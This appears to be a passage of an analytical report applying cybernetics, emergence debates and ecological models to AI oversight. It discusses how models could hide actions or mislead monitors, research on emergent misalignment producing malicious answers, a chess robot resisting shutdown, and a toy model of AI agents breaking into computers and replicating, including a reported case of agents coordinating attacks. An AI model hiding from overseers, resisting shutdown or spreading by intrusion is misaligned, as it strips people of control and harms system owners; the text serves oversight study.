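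The model is on the list because software can also be a controller. Nobody can usefully fine a model, so its developers have to meet its duty through training and technical limits. The police are on the list because their screening seems to have worked, and a good analysis includes the controls that limited the damage.

A technical block on submissions would have been better than Anthropic's list of prohibitions. Even a longer list that included forms might have omitted restaurant bookings or product reviews, while a block would cover all of these, whether the model submitted the form out of habit or to complete its task. The analysis also makes the monitoring duty more precise. Telling staff to be vigilant helps little if they can't see what the model submits, but an automatic alert could reach them within minutes.

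The method's results depend on who draws the diagram, because a company that analyses its own accident could leave out the managers who set the budget for monitoring. If a model may pursue goals, analysts also need to ask how it could evade each control and whether it could make the monitoring data misleading, questions they rarely have to ask about aircraft or factories.

Leveson discourages investigators from looking for someone to blame, because employees who fear punishment hide their mistakes. But an injured person may still be owed compensation, and a diagram of the system doesn't show who owes it. Making the company pay while protecting employees who report problems could serve both aims. The penalty for concealing an incident would need to be larger than the penalty for disclosing one, or the company would have a reason not to look for incidents.

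Assigning duties is harder when AI agents have different owners. Suppose two airlines use agents to set fares, and each agent learns to match the other's increases, though neither airline asked for this. Each airline controls its own agent, but nobody controls the two together. A control structure would show this gap, which is more helpful than saying that high fares "emerged". Lawmakers could then require each airline to test how its agent responds to a rival's prices, and give the competition authority access to both agents' records.

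## Cybernetics and whether a systems account can include purpose

Leveson's diagrams, in which commands go down and information comes back up, use ideas from cybernetics, a science of complex systems that flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s. Its founders wrote a great deal about purpose, so their work is a good test of the complaint that describing AI as a system requires leaving out what it is trying to achieve.

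### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to help anti-aircraft gunners. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it had to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They then worked out a more general theory with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, such as reaching a particular object. A torpedo that seeks its target therefore behaves purposefully, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody built it for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition to reach.

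They admitted that this definition was vague, so they added a mechanism. A torpedo receives signals from the ship and turns according to the gap between its own course and the ship's position. This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat. Philosophers had distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to make a future event cause a present one. Feedback avoids this problem because the torpedo responds to signals that reach it in the present.

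Feedback can also defeat its own purpose. Suppose that a machine steers towards a moving light and that each correction is $k$ times its current error $e$. Its next error is

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-k)\,e$$

If $k$ is 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If $k$ is 2.5, the machine swings 15 degrees too far the other way, then 22.5 degrees back, and misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed much the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water because the hand swings ever more widely as it nears the mouth. A regulator who overreacts to every incident report could likewise swing between banning AI tools and ignoring them.

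A systems account can include purpose if purpose is defined as the condition that feedback restores. This definition is broad enough to cover a thermostat, which stricter modern definitions of an agent exclude unless they include its designers. An overseer can apply it by disturbing a system and seeing what it corrects, but this doesn't show whether anyone should want that result.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

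By 1960 a checkers program could, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, beat the person who wrote it. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, concluded that a machine can escape people's control without being more intelligent than they are, if it acts so fast that they understand what it did only after the damage is done.

Wiener imagined a factory owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because it kept running for six months after it should have stopped. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 unsaleable bottles a day. An owner who checks every week would find 70,000 of them, and one who checks after six months would find 1.8 million. The factory has the wrong purpose in both cases, but only the owner who checks every week avoids bankruptcy.

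An off switch only helps if the owner knows when to use it. Wiener compared an owner who doesn't know to a patient whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't feel where their limbs are. If people can't step in quickly enough, "the purpose put into the machine" has to be the one they really want. For instance, a machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points but destroy the country it was defending. Wiener had been making this argument for years. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes a 1949 draft for the *New York Times* in which he predicted that machines would do what people asked for instead of what they ought to have asked for.

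Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

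This is mostly compatible with the warning. The bottle factory has no will, and everything it does follows from what its owner put in. Even subsidiary intentions could cause trouble. For example, Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off only because somebody told it to play chess.

The main disagreement was about whether people would keep understanding their machines. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports Samuel's view that people will stay in control because they must understand a task better than the machine to instruct it. This was reasonable for a program whose rules Samuel had written, but it poorly describes today's models, which learn from examples and rewards and often work in ways their developers can't explain. Samuel allowed for one exception, an artificial brain that acted independently, but thought it about as likely as every American having a heart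 attack on the same night. His estimate assumed that engineers would have to copy the brain's wiring, but today's neural networks were built without doing that.

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), Samuel called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", but he also noted that the fully automatic factory still didn't exist. Twenty years without the harms Wiener feared are therefore weak evidence against his warning, because nobody had yet built the machines it was about.

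### How many responses an overseer needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety: to succeed, a regulator needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it must counter.

Ashby presented it as a game played on a table. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The regulator sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose a shop's chatbot can go wrong in 12 distinct ways, and the clerk who oversees it has three responses. Ashby first assumed that no column contains the same outcome twice, so that one response never has the same result for two different problems. Each outcome then appears at most three times in the whole table, once per column, and can cover at most three of the 12 rows. Therefore

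$$\text{number of outcomes} \geq \frac{12}{3} = 4$$

If only one outcome is acceptable to the shop, at least nine of the 12 problems will end badly, however clever the clerk is.

The assumption is a strong one. If the clerk's responses include switching the chatbot off, all 12 problems can end in the same way, with no chatbot. Ashby allowed for this. If each response can give the same outcome for up to $k$ disturbances, then $D$ disturbances and $R$ responses leave at least

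$$\frac{D}{kR}$$

outcomes, rounded up to a whole number.

| Situation | Disturbances ($D$) | Responses ($R$) | $k$ | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 12 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The clerk gets three more responses | 12 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| The shop halves what can go wrong | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The shop cuts it to a quarter | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Each response works for four problems | 12 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

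A versatile AI makes $D$ very large. A model that can use any website may cause hundreds of kinds of trouble, and no clerk has hundreds of responses ready. Narrowing what the AI may do helps as much as adding responses, and it is often easier. For example, the technical block on submitting forms would have stopped the false police tip.

A large $D$ doesn't make oversight hopeless, though. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids many different poisons. Human overseers also have single responses that work against many dangers, including pausing a system, undoing its last action and refusing it access to money. But these responses also stop useful work, so an overseer who relies on them loses some of the benefit of a versatile AI.

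Ashby's regulator also observes the disturbance before responding. If the clerk can't tell the 12 problems apart, they must all get the same response, and under the original assumption all 12 outcomes remain possible. A model that hides what it is doing therefore reduces its overseers' control, even if they have all the same responses available.

The same limit applies to how much overseers can read. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre in ways that take a million bits a day to describe. The general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. Together they deliver

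$$10 \times 60 \times 480 \times 2 = 576{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

or about 6% of the ten million that complete regulation would need. Ashby even concluded that Hitler's personal control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power". Dictators get around this by using subordinates, and overseers of AI can use automated monitors, but then somebody has to oversee the monitors.

The law is a theorem about counting, so no experiment can refute it, but someone has to find the numbers in the table to know whether it applies to a particular AI system. The law also leaves the choice of target open. Ashby added a separate controller who decides which outcome the regulator should aim for, and showed that a perfect regulator gives this controller complete power over the result. This is Wiener's problem again, because the better a machine is at reaching its target, the more depends on who sets the target and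 how well they choose it.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to show that anyone who wants to control a system must model it. Their theorem shows less than the title suggests, but people who write about AI sometimes repeat the title as if it settled how much overseers need to understand.

Let the system be in state $s$ while the regulator takes action $r$, and let the two together determine an outcome $z$. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

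$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if it makes entropy as low as possible.

Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to B. It could lower the entropy by always choosing whichever outcome is already more common overall, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can still switch between actions that lead to the same outcome, but this doesn't lower the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes exactly one action in each state, $r = h(s)$.

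"Model" here means only that rule, $h$. A hotel porter who holds up an umbrella when it rains and puts it away when it stops has such a rule, and doesn't need to know anything about clouds. A porter who holds up the umbrella in all weather has one too, because $h$ may give the same action for every state. Conant and Ashby also concede that some equally successful regulators aren't models, though they call these unnecessarily complex, so the word "every" in their title is wrong even by their own definitions. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the main result "correct but trivial".

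Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. If a cleaning service keeps them clean on 80% of days, the entropy of the outcome is about 0.72 bits. If the service stops work, the streets are filthy every day and the entropy falls to zero, so the idle service is the better regulator by the theorem's standard. Another commenter replied that a "good" regulator in this sense only keeps outcomes regular, and that the paper defines success openly. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't justify citing the theorem to show how to get good outcomes.

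John Wentworth's original post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, proposes a version of the theorem in which the regulator does need to contain a model. The regulator first learns about the system, can keep only a limited summary of what it learned, and only later finds out its task. Students who may take one page of notes into an exam can just write down the answer if they know the only question in advance, but if the question could be about any part of the course, the best page is a summary of the course. Similarly, if any change in the system could change the best action, the smallest summary that allows the best performance contains exactly what the regulator could learn about the system.

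This gives some reason to expect that an AI trained on a wide range of tasks will build an internal model of its surroundings, which may include the people who test it. The result holds exactly only for a regulator that performs perfectly and stores nothing unnecessary, and no real AI system does both.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem differently. An observer first chooses a "good set" of states, such as those where a room is between 19°C and 25°C. A thermostat is a good regulator if the room and thermostat stay in the good set forever from some range of starting conditions. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from its sensors. But the beliefs may be trivial, which is how simple robots with no apparent model can still do their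 jobs.

In their account, the observer supplies the goal, which isn't a physical property of the machine. Another observer could supply a different goal, though the machine's behaviour limits which interpretations work. Biologists already use two descriptions side by side. On AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth said that they talk about *E. coli* bacteria gathering information and making decisions, but their actual models are simple dynamical systems with no decisions in them.

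How much an overseer needs to understand a model depends on the job. A clerk who cancels every refund above £50 doesn't need to know how the chatbot works. Someone who has to judge whatever a general-purpose model might do next year is more like the students with one page of notes, and has good reason to study the model itself.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Stafford Beer, the British management theorist who led Chile's Cybersyn project, applied cybernetics to organisations. His best-known maxim is that the purpose of a system is what it does. In a 2001 lecture, he recommended this maxim as a better starting point than good intentions or official statements, because there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do.

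In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in a post called "Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does". If it were true, Alexander wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. Systems fail and have side effects. Alexander complained that people mostly use the maxim to suggest that an institution secretly wants its worst results.

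These examples show that the maxim fails as a literal definition. Its defenders correctly say that Beer meant it as a way to begin an investigation, but that doesn't explain how the investigation should proceed. A better defence uses the 1943 idea of feedback and takes "what it does" to mean what the system restores after a disturbance. If a hospital's cure rate falls from two-thirds to a half, its doctors look for the cause, but if a new drug raises the rate to 90%, nobody tries to lower it again. Similarly, if the city buys electric buses, nobody burns diesel to restore the old emissions.

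The test can also give us reason to doubt a stated purpose. Suppose an AI company says it wants to detect incidents quickly, but whenever a new tool speeds up detection, managers cut the monitoring staff until the delay is two months again. The company's claim is then hard to believe, though the managers may not want the delay for its own sake. If they get extra money for monitoring and the delay shrinks for good, they were protecting the budget. If they find another way to slow detection, they probably prefer not to know about incidents.

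This version of the maxim can direct investigators' attention to a persistent result, but they still have to find out whether anyone chose it. Traffic jams, for example, often return after a city widens a road, so by this test the road system restores congestion, though no driver wants it.

### From steering to order without a controller

Complexity science inherited much of this work. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* names Beer, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the ecologist Robert May as people Ashby influenced. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, presents today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of Wiener's cybernetics.

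Wiener and Ashby mostly asked how a machine, an animal or a person keeps something on target, but later researchers became more interested in order that appears with nobody in charge, as when starlings form a flock. Ladyman and Wiesner make the absence of a central controller one of their conditions for a complex system.

Asking only how order arises is a sensible way to study starlings, because nobody set a target for the flock or can change one. AI systems usually have owners who can set and change their targets. A researcher who asks only how order arises among a company's AI agents could describe their behaviour accurately without mentioning what the company told them to aim for, how anyone would notice an error, or who could correct it in time. Cybernetic diagrams had a place for each of these, and people who use complexity science to think about AI oversight can add them back without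 giving up the rest of their vocabulary.

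## Whether emergence predicts sudden new abilities

Researchers who study order without a controller often expect it to appear suddenly, as ice does. This expectation leads to the network framing's best-known forecast about AI, which is that new abilities will appear abruptly and without warning as developers build larger models. If the forecast is right, a regulator can't prepare for next year's model by testing the current one.

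### From magnets to language models

The idea goes back to Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*. Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern everything, but denied that anyone could rebuild the rest of science from them. Anderson argued that each level of complexity needs new laws and concepts, so psychology isn't just applied biology. Physicists already had a theory, called broken symmetry, of how a change in quantity becomes a change in kind. For example, the laws that govern the atoms in a piece of iron favour no direction, but when hot iron cools below about 770°C, neighbouring atoms line up magnetically and the iron can become a magnet. Physicists call such a change a phase transition.

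Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) applied the idea of emergence to AI in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, as Kolt and colleagues later did with the example of freezing water. Wei and Tay's team called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Most of their evidence came from published results, which they plotted against the amount of computation used in training. On a test of short arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and versions of Google's LaMDA did so until they reached 68 billion.

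The best evidence of unpredictability in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" comes from a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected a flaw in its design or training method. Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

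But the comparison with physics only partly supports the forecast. Water freezes suddenly at a predictable temperature, whereas model size is a poor predictor of when a new ability will appear. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing, although LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large had not, perhaps because PaLM was trained on better data.

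### How a test can create a jump

Suppose an AI agent has to complete 30 steps to break into a company's network, and any failure ruins the attempt. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the attempt succeeds with probability $p^{30}$.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole task succeeds | Average failures in 30 separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 6 |
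| 0.90 | 4% | 3 |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.3 |

If an evaluator records only successful break-ins, models seem to make almost no progress for a long time and then leap ahead, but if the evaluator counts failed steps, the same models improve steadily.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this argument to explain most of the reported jumps. They tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on two kinds of arithmetic problems. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, ability seemed to appear suddenly on problems with longer answers. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. They also tested the models on many more problems, and even the smallest model got more right than chance would explain.

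They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the option the model rates most likely is the right one. They also produced an apparent jump themselves, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks improved steadily as they grew, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right.

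Wei's team had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that larger models gave the correct answer more probability, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't use this trend to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply.

A criminal whose tool used to succeed 4% of the time and now succeeds 75% of the time has become much more dangerous, even if the individual steps improved smoothly. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* therefore went too far in suggesting that the result from Schaeffer's team might end worries about unpredictable abilities. The team did not claim that abilities can never emerge.

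Given this result, overseers can anticipate the danger by measuring the reliability of each step. The measurements would have to be precise, because an overseer who expects 97% reliability per step when the true figure will be 99% forecasts an overall success rate of 40% instead of 74%. Real steps also aren't independent, and an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

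### Where the dispute stands

Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of their size. On two collections of exam questions, performance rose sharply once the loss fell below a certain point, under two continuous measures as well as ordinary marking. Developers can forecast the loss fairly well, so knowing the tipping point would help them predict when an ability will appear. But nobody knows the tipping point for an ability that no model has shown yet.

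*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition and differed only in the random choices made during training. Their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure. Whether a model acquires an ability may therefore depend partly on luck. If so, a test that finds no sign of an ability in one model is weaker evidence that another model trained the same way, apart from those random choices, also lacks it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures jumped together, which suggests that the network really did reorganise internally. It is uncertain how far this result from small models extends to large ones.

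In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still reported disagreement over whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump in performance persists with a different measure, a different selection of questions and different prompt wording, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

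Smooth overall trends don't rule out surprises on single tasks. Suppose that models master 100 tasks, each abruptly and at a different model size. The average score then rises one point at a time and looks smooth, but it doesn't show which task models will master next. Schaeffer's team took seriously a similar hypothesis, that neural networks learn many small, separate skills and larger ones have room for more of them. A regulator who fears a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks, has to test for it directly.

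### What complexity scientists mean by emergence

Some complexity scientists think most of this debate misuses their word. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, say that emergence requires a new and shorter description of a system, one that predicts its behaviour without the details. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as pressure and mass, without following any molecule. On their reading, this is what Anderson meant by "different", and the change needn't be sudden. They expect a genuine case to meet at least some of five conditions:

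- Adding parts gives the system a new internal organisation that a simpler description can capture.
- The system changes rapidly into a state that calls for a new description.
- The system uses a compressed representation of its data.
- It discovers a small set of building blocks from which it can reconstruct the regularities in the data.
- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

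A jump in a test score doesn't by itself meet any of these conditions. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last missing piece, but that doesn't make its ability emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also point out that temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines a huge body of text with billions of connected parameters. Much of what the model can do may come from knowledge that was already in the text.

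One of the more promising cases of emergence that Krakauer and colleagues discussed in 2025 is a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, though nobody had shown it a board. But another study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on the representation to choose moves. Krakauer and colleagues concluded that the evidence for emergence in language models was provocative but incomplete.

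In the physicists' sense, emergence makes a system easier to predict and control, because a few quantities can describe it in place of billions. People who call AI emergent often mean that nobody can predict or control it, so the two senses have opposite implications for oversight.

### Does the word explain anything?

In *The Futility of Emergence* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky makes the more basic complaint that almost everything larger than a quark arises from the interaction of smaller parts, so calling intelligence "emergent" gives us "no new predictions". He suggests deleting the word from a sentence and checking whether anything is lost. He accepts "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, as in "Chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms", because physicists can specify those interactions and calculate their results.

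Calling something emergent can be informative. A driver in a traffic jam may assume that there has been a crash ahead, and someone who calls the jam emergent is denying this. The word can keep an investigator from searching for a single broken part or a secret plan, but it doesn't help them decide where to look next. Wei's team used "emergent" as a label for a pattern and admitted that there were few compelling explanations of it, so the complaint that the word is empty applies less to them than to people who cite the label as a cause.

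### Emergent misalignment

An experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) provides a good test of the complaint. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course.

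Researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment". "Emergent" here means that the misbehaviour spread beyond the training task. Readers can't tell from the word why it spread, which models are at risk or how to stop it. The effect doesn't require a large model, since researchers have produced it in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identified some of the missing parts. The OpenAI team compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million patterns called features. One feature that became more active after fine-tuning normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models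 made them behave better.

Wang and colleagues infer that a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them bad, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad character because such a character would give that advice, and the model also takes on the character's other habits.

This account makes predictions, unlike the word "emergent". If a character is responsible for the misbehaviour, its feature should become more active before the misbehaviour increases or as it does. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of good and bad examples and found that the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. Behavioural tests showed no misalignment until the proportion of bad examples was between 25% and 75%. The account also suggests that the damage should be easy to reverse, since the model can still play its usual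 character. Training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers.

Later experiments tested whether the structure exists before fine-tuning. In a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf identified a small set of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

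The explanation is still incomplete. Nadaf's block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a practical safeguard. In Nadaf's fine-tuned models, insecure code caused no more misalignment than the version for a security course, so that part of the original finding may not hold for every model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) showed that adjusting single features could control misalignment in four other models, but only a fifth of the features picked as likely causes produced it. Fine-tuning on human-written stories about villains didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same material did.

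Even so, a "persona" comes closer than a jump in test scores to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because one internal quantity helps predict behaviour on many unrelated subjects. Phase transitions have also become more useful here, because they can come with a warning sign that developers can watch for. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), researchers have found that models learn the misaligned directions within a narrow window of training, and that the size of the training updates peaks well before behaviour changes.

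### What an overseer may infer

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that the ability to break into networks "emerged" in its latest model. The regulator may infer that tests of the previous model didn't detect the ability, but not that the previous model was far from having it. If that model failed all 100 attempts at the 30-step break-in, its true success rate could still have been about 3%, which corresponds to

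$$0.03^{1/30} \approx 0.89$$

or 89% reliability on each step. The regulator should ask how many attempts the developer made and how far each one got. If the records show reliability per step rising steadily from model to model, the developer could have seen the break-ins coming, and "emerged" is no excuse for missing them.

If the ability still seems to have appeared suddenly, the regulator has a reason to test every new model directly for it, whatever the average scores predict. The regulator should also require new tests after fine-tuning, since training on a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples never mention. Where the developer can examine the model's internal features, the regulator should ask for those results too, because a model that scores zero on a behavioural test may still cause trouble later.

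## Whether ecological and network models predict how groups of AI agents behave

People who describe AI as an ecosystem or a network expect groups of AI agents to behave in ways that tests of single agents don't reveal. Some researchers have turned these metaphors into mathematical models whose predictions we can check.

### How much connection a system can bear

In the mid-twentieth century, most ecologists assumed that ecosystems were more stable when they had more species and more links between species. Thorne (2026) recounts in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited* how Robert May challenged this assumption in 1972, building on computer simulations by Gardner and by Ashby, who also formulated the law of requisite variety.

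May imagined $S$ species living at steady numbers. Each would recover from a small disturbance if it lived alone, and May set the speed of this recovery to 1. The species then affect one another at random. $C$ is the chance that one species directly affects another, and $\sigma$ is the typical strength of such an effect compared with the speed of recovery. Effects are as likely to be positive as negative. For large $S$, the system almost certainly recovers from small disturbances if

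$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < 1$$

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is greater than 1.

The square root appears because each species is affected by about $SC$ others. Effects in random directions partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of their number. Once this total exceeds the species' own tendency to recover, a small disturbance grows.

Suppose $C$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.3. A system of 100 parts has a value of $0.3\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ and is stable, while a system of 200 parts has a value of $0.3\sqrt{20} \approx 1.34$ and is unstable. The system loses stability at about 111 parts, even though no part has become less reliable.

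May also found that stability depends on how the links are arranged. A system of 12 species with 15% of the possible links is almost never stable. If the same number of links fall within three separate groups of four, the system is stable about 35% of the time. This gives some mathematical support to the firebreaks that Sanyal and his colleagues want between AI systems. But May's groups had no links between them, and companies usually connect their agents because they want them to work together.

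### Where AI networks differ from May's model

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) lists May's assumptions, including that the effects species have on one another average zero and that every species regulates itself equally strongly. Networks of AI agents probably violate both assumptions.

Agents that copy one another tend to push in the same direction. Suppose each agent listens to ten others, and each of the ten influences it with a strength of 0.15. If all the agents make the same error, each receives a total push towards that error of $10 \times 0.15 = 1.5$, which is more than its recovery of 1, so the error grows. Because the pushes don't cancel, their total rises in proportion to the number of connections instead of its square root. May's condition can therefore make a network of similar agents look safer than it is.

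Groups of AI agents may not recover from errors by themselves. A rabbit population that grows too large runs short of food and shrinks again, but a false entry that an agent writes in a shared database stays there until somebody corrects it.

Other departures make a network safer. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems*, extended May's work to predators and prey. More rabbits mean more foxes, but more foxes mean fewer rabbits, so the two effects have opposite signs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two effects in each pair, the condition becomes

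$$\sigma\sqrt{SC}\,(1+\rho) < 1$$

With $\rho = -0.5$, the unstable system of 200 parts has a value of 0.67 and is stable again. An AI agent and its reviewer could have a similar relationship, because more faults lead to more corrections, which lead to fewer faults. The number of connections therefore matters less than how the connected parts affect each other.

Thorne concludes that ecologists should ask which structures keep large systems stable, instead of whether large systems are unstable. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) similarly treats May's model as a counterexample to the idea that complexity guarantees stability. The model is useful for questioning the claim that a large and varied AI industry must be robust, but it doesn't forecast how any particular network will behave.

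Ecologists have also largely abandoned the idea of a balance of nature, in which an undisturbed ecosystem settles at a natural level and returns to it. Populations rise and fall, fires and storms keep changing forests, and a clear lake can turn murky and stay that way. But the word "ecosystem" still suggests a balance, so a lawmaker who hears that AI is an ecosystem may expect competition between companies to correct any excess. Ecology gives no reason to expect this. Stability also isn't always desirable, since a murky lake may be just as stable as a clear one.

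### When a group of agents could keep growing

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when a group of AI agents could grow out of control by breaking into computers and setting up more agents there. The question is more pressing since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to coordinate attacks on outside systems. Their growth equation is

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu]$$

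Here $N$ is the number of agents, and $\tau$ is the average length of a joint attempt to add agents. The attempt succeeds with probability $p(N)$, in which case it adds $\kappa$ new agents for each existing one. During the same time, a fraction $\mu$ of the agents disappear, perhaps because somebody finds them or they run out of computing time.

If $\kappa$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0.1, the population grows only when $p(N)$ exceeds $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. With a 10% chance of success, a population of 1,000 agents gains 50 members and loses 100 on average. With a 30% chance, it gains an average of 150 and loses 100.

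If each agent works alone, its chance of success doesn't depend on how many others there are. Ten agents and ten thousand will then both decline if the chance is below 20%, and both grow if it is higher. Cooperation changes this. Crawley and Tanaka compare a break-in to searching a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level multiplies the number of paths to explore, and the agents can divide these paths among themselves. With some further assumptions, they get

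$$p(N) = 1 - (1-p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate that testers measured with $N_0$ agents, and $\beta$ expresses how much the agents gain from cooperating. Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by $2^{-\beta}$.

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.035. The success rate reaches 20% when the group has

$$N_{\text{crit}} = 16\left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{1/0.035} \approx 463$$

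members. A group smaller than this shrinks and a larger one grows, though the individual agents are equally capable in both. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish on its own.

A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see a shrinking population and might wrongly conclude that larger groups were safe. Testing 32 wouldn't help much, because the success rate would rise only from 10% to about 12%, and measuring such a small difference reliably would take thousands of attempts. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to enlarge groups gradually in controlled environments and measure how their abilities change. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks cover no more than 16 agents.

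Crawley and Tanaka call their work a "toy theory" and don't claim that any existing group is near a threshold. The number 463 depends heavily on their assumptions about cooperation, as their alternative assumptions show.

| How useful work changes as agents join | Sizes at which the group grows |
|---|---|
| It rises in proportion to their number | Above about 463 |
| It rises more slowly, as $N^{0.72}$ | Above about 1,714 |
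| It levels off at a scale of about 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
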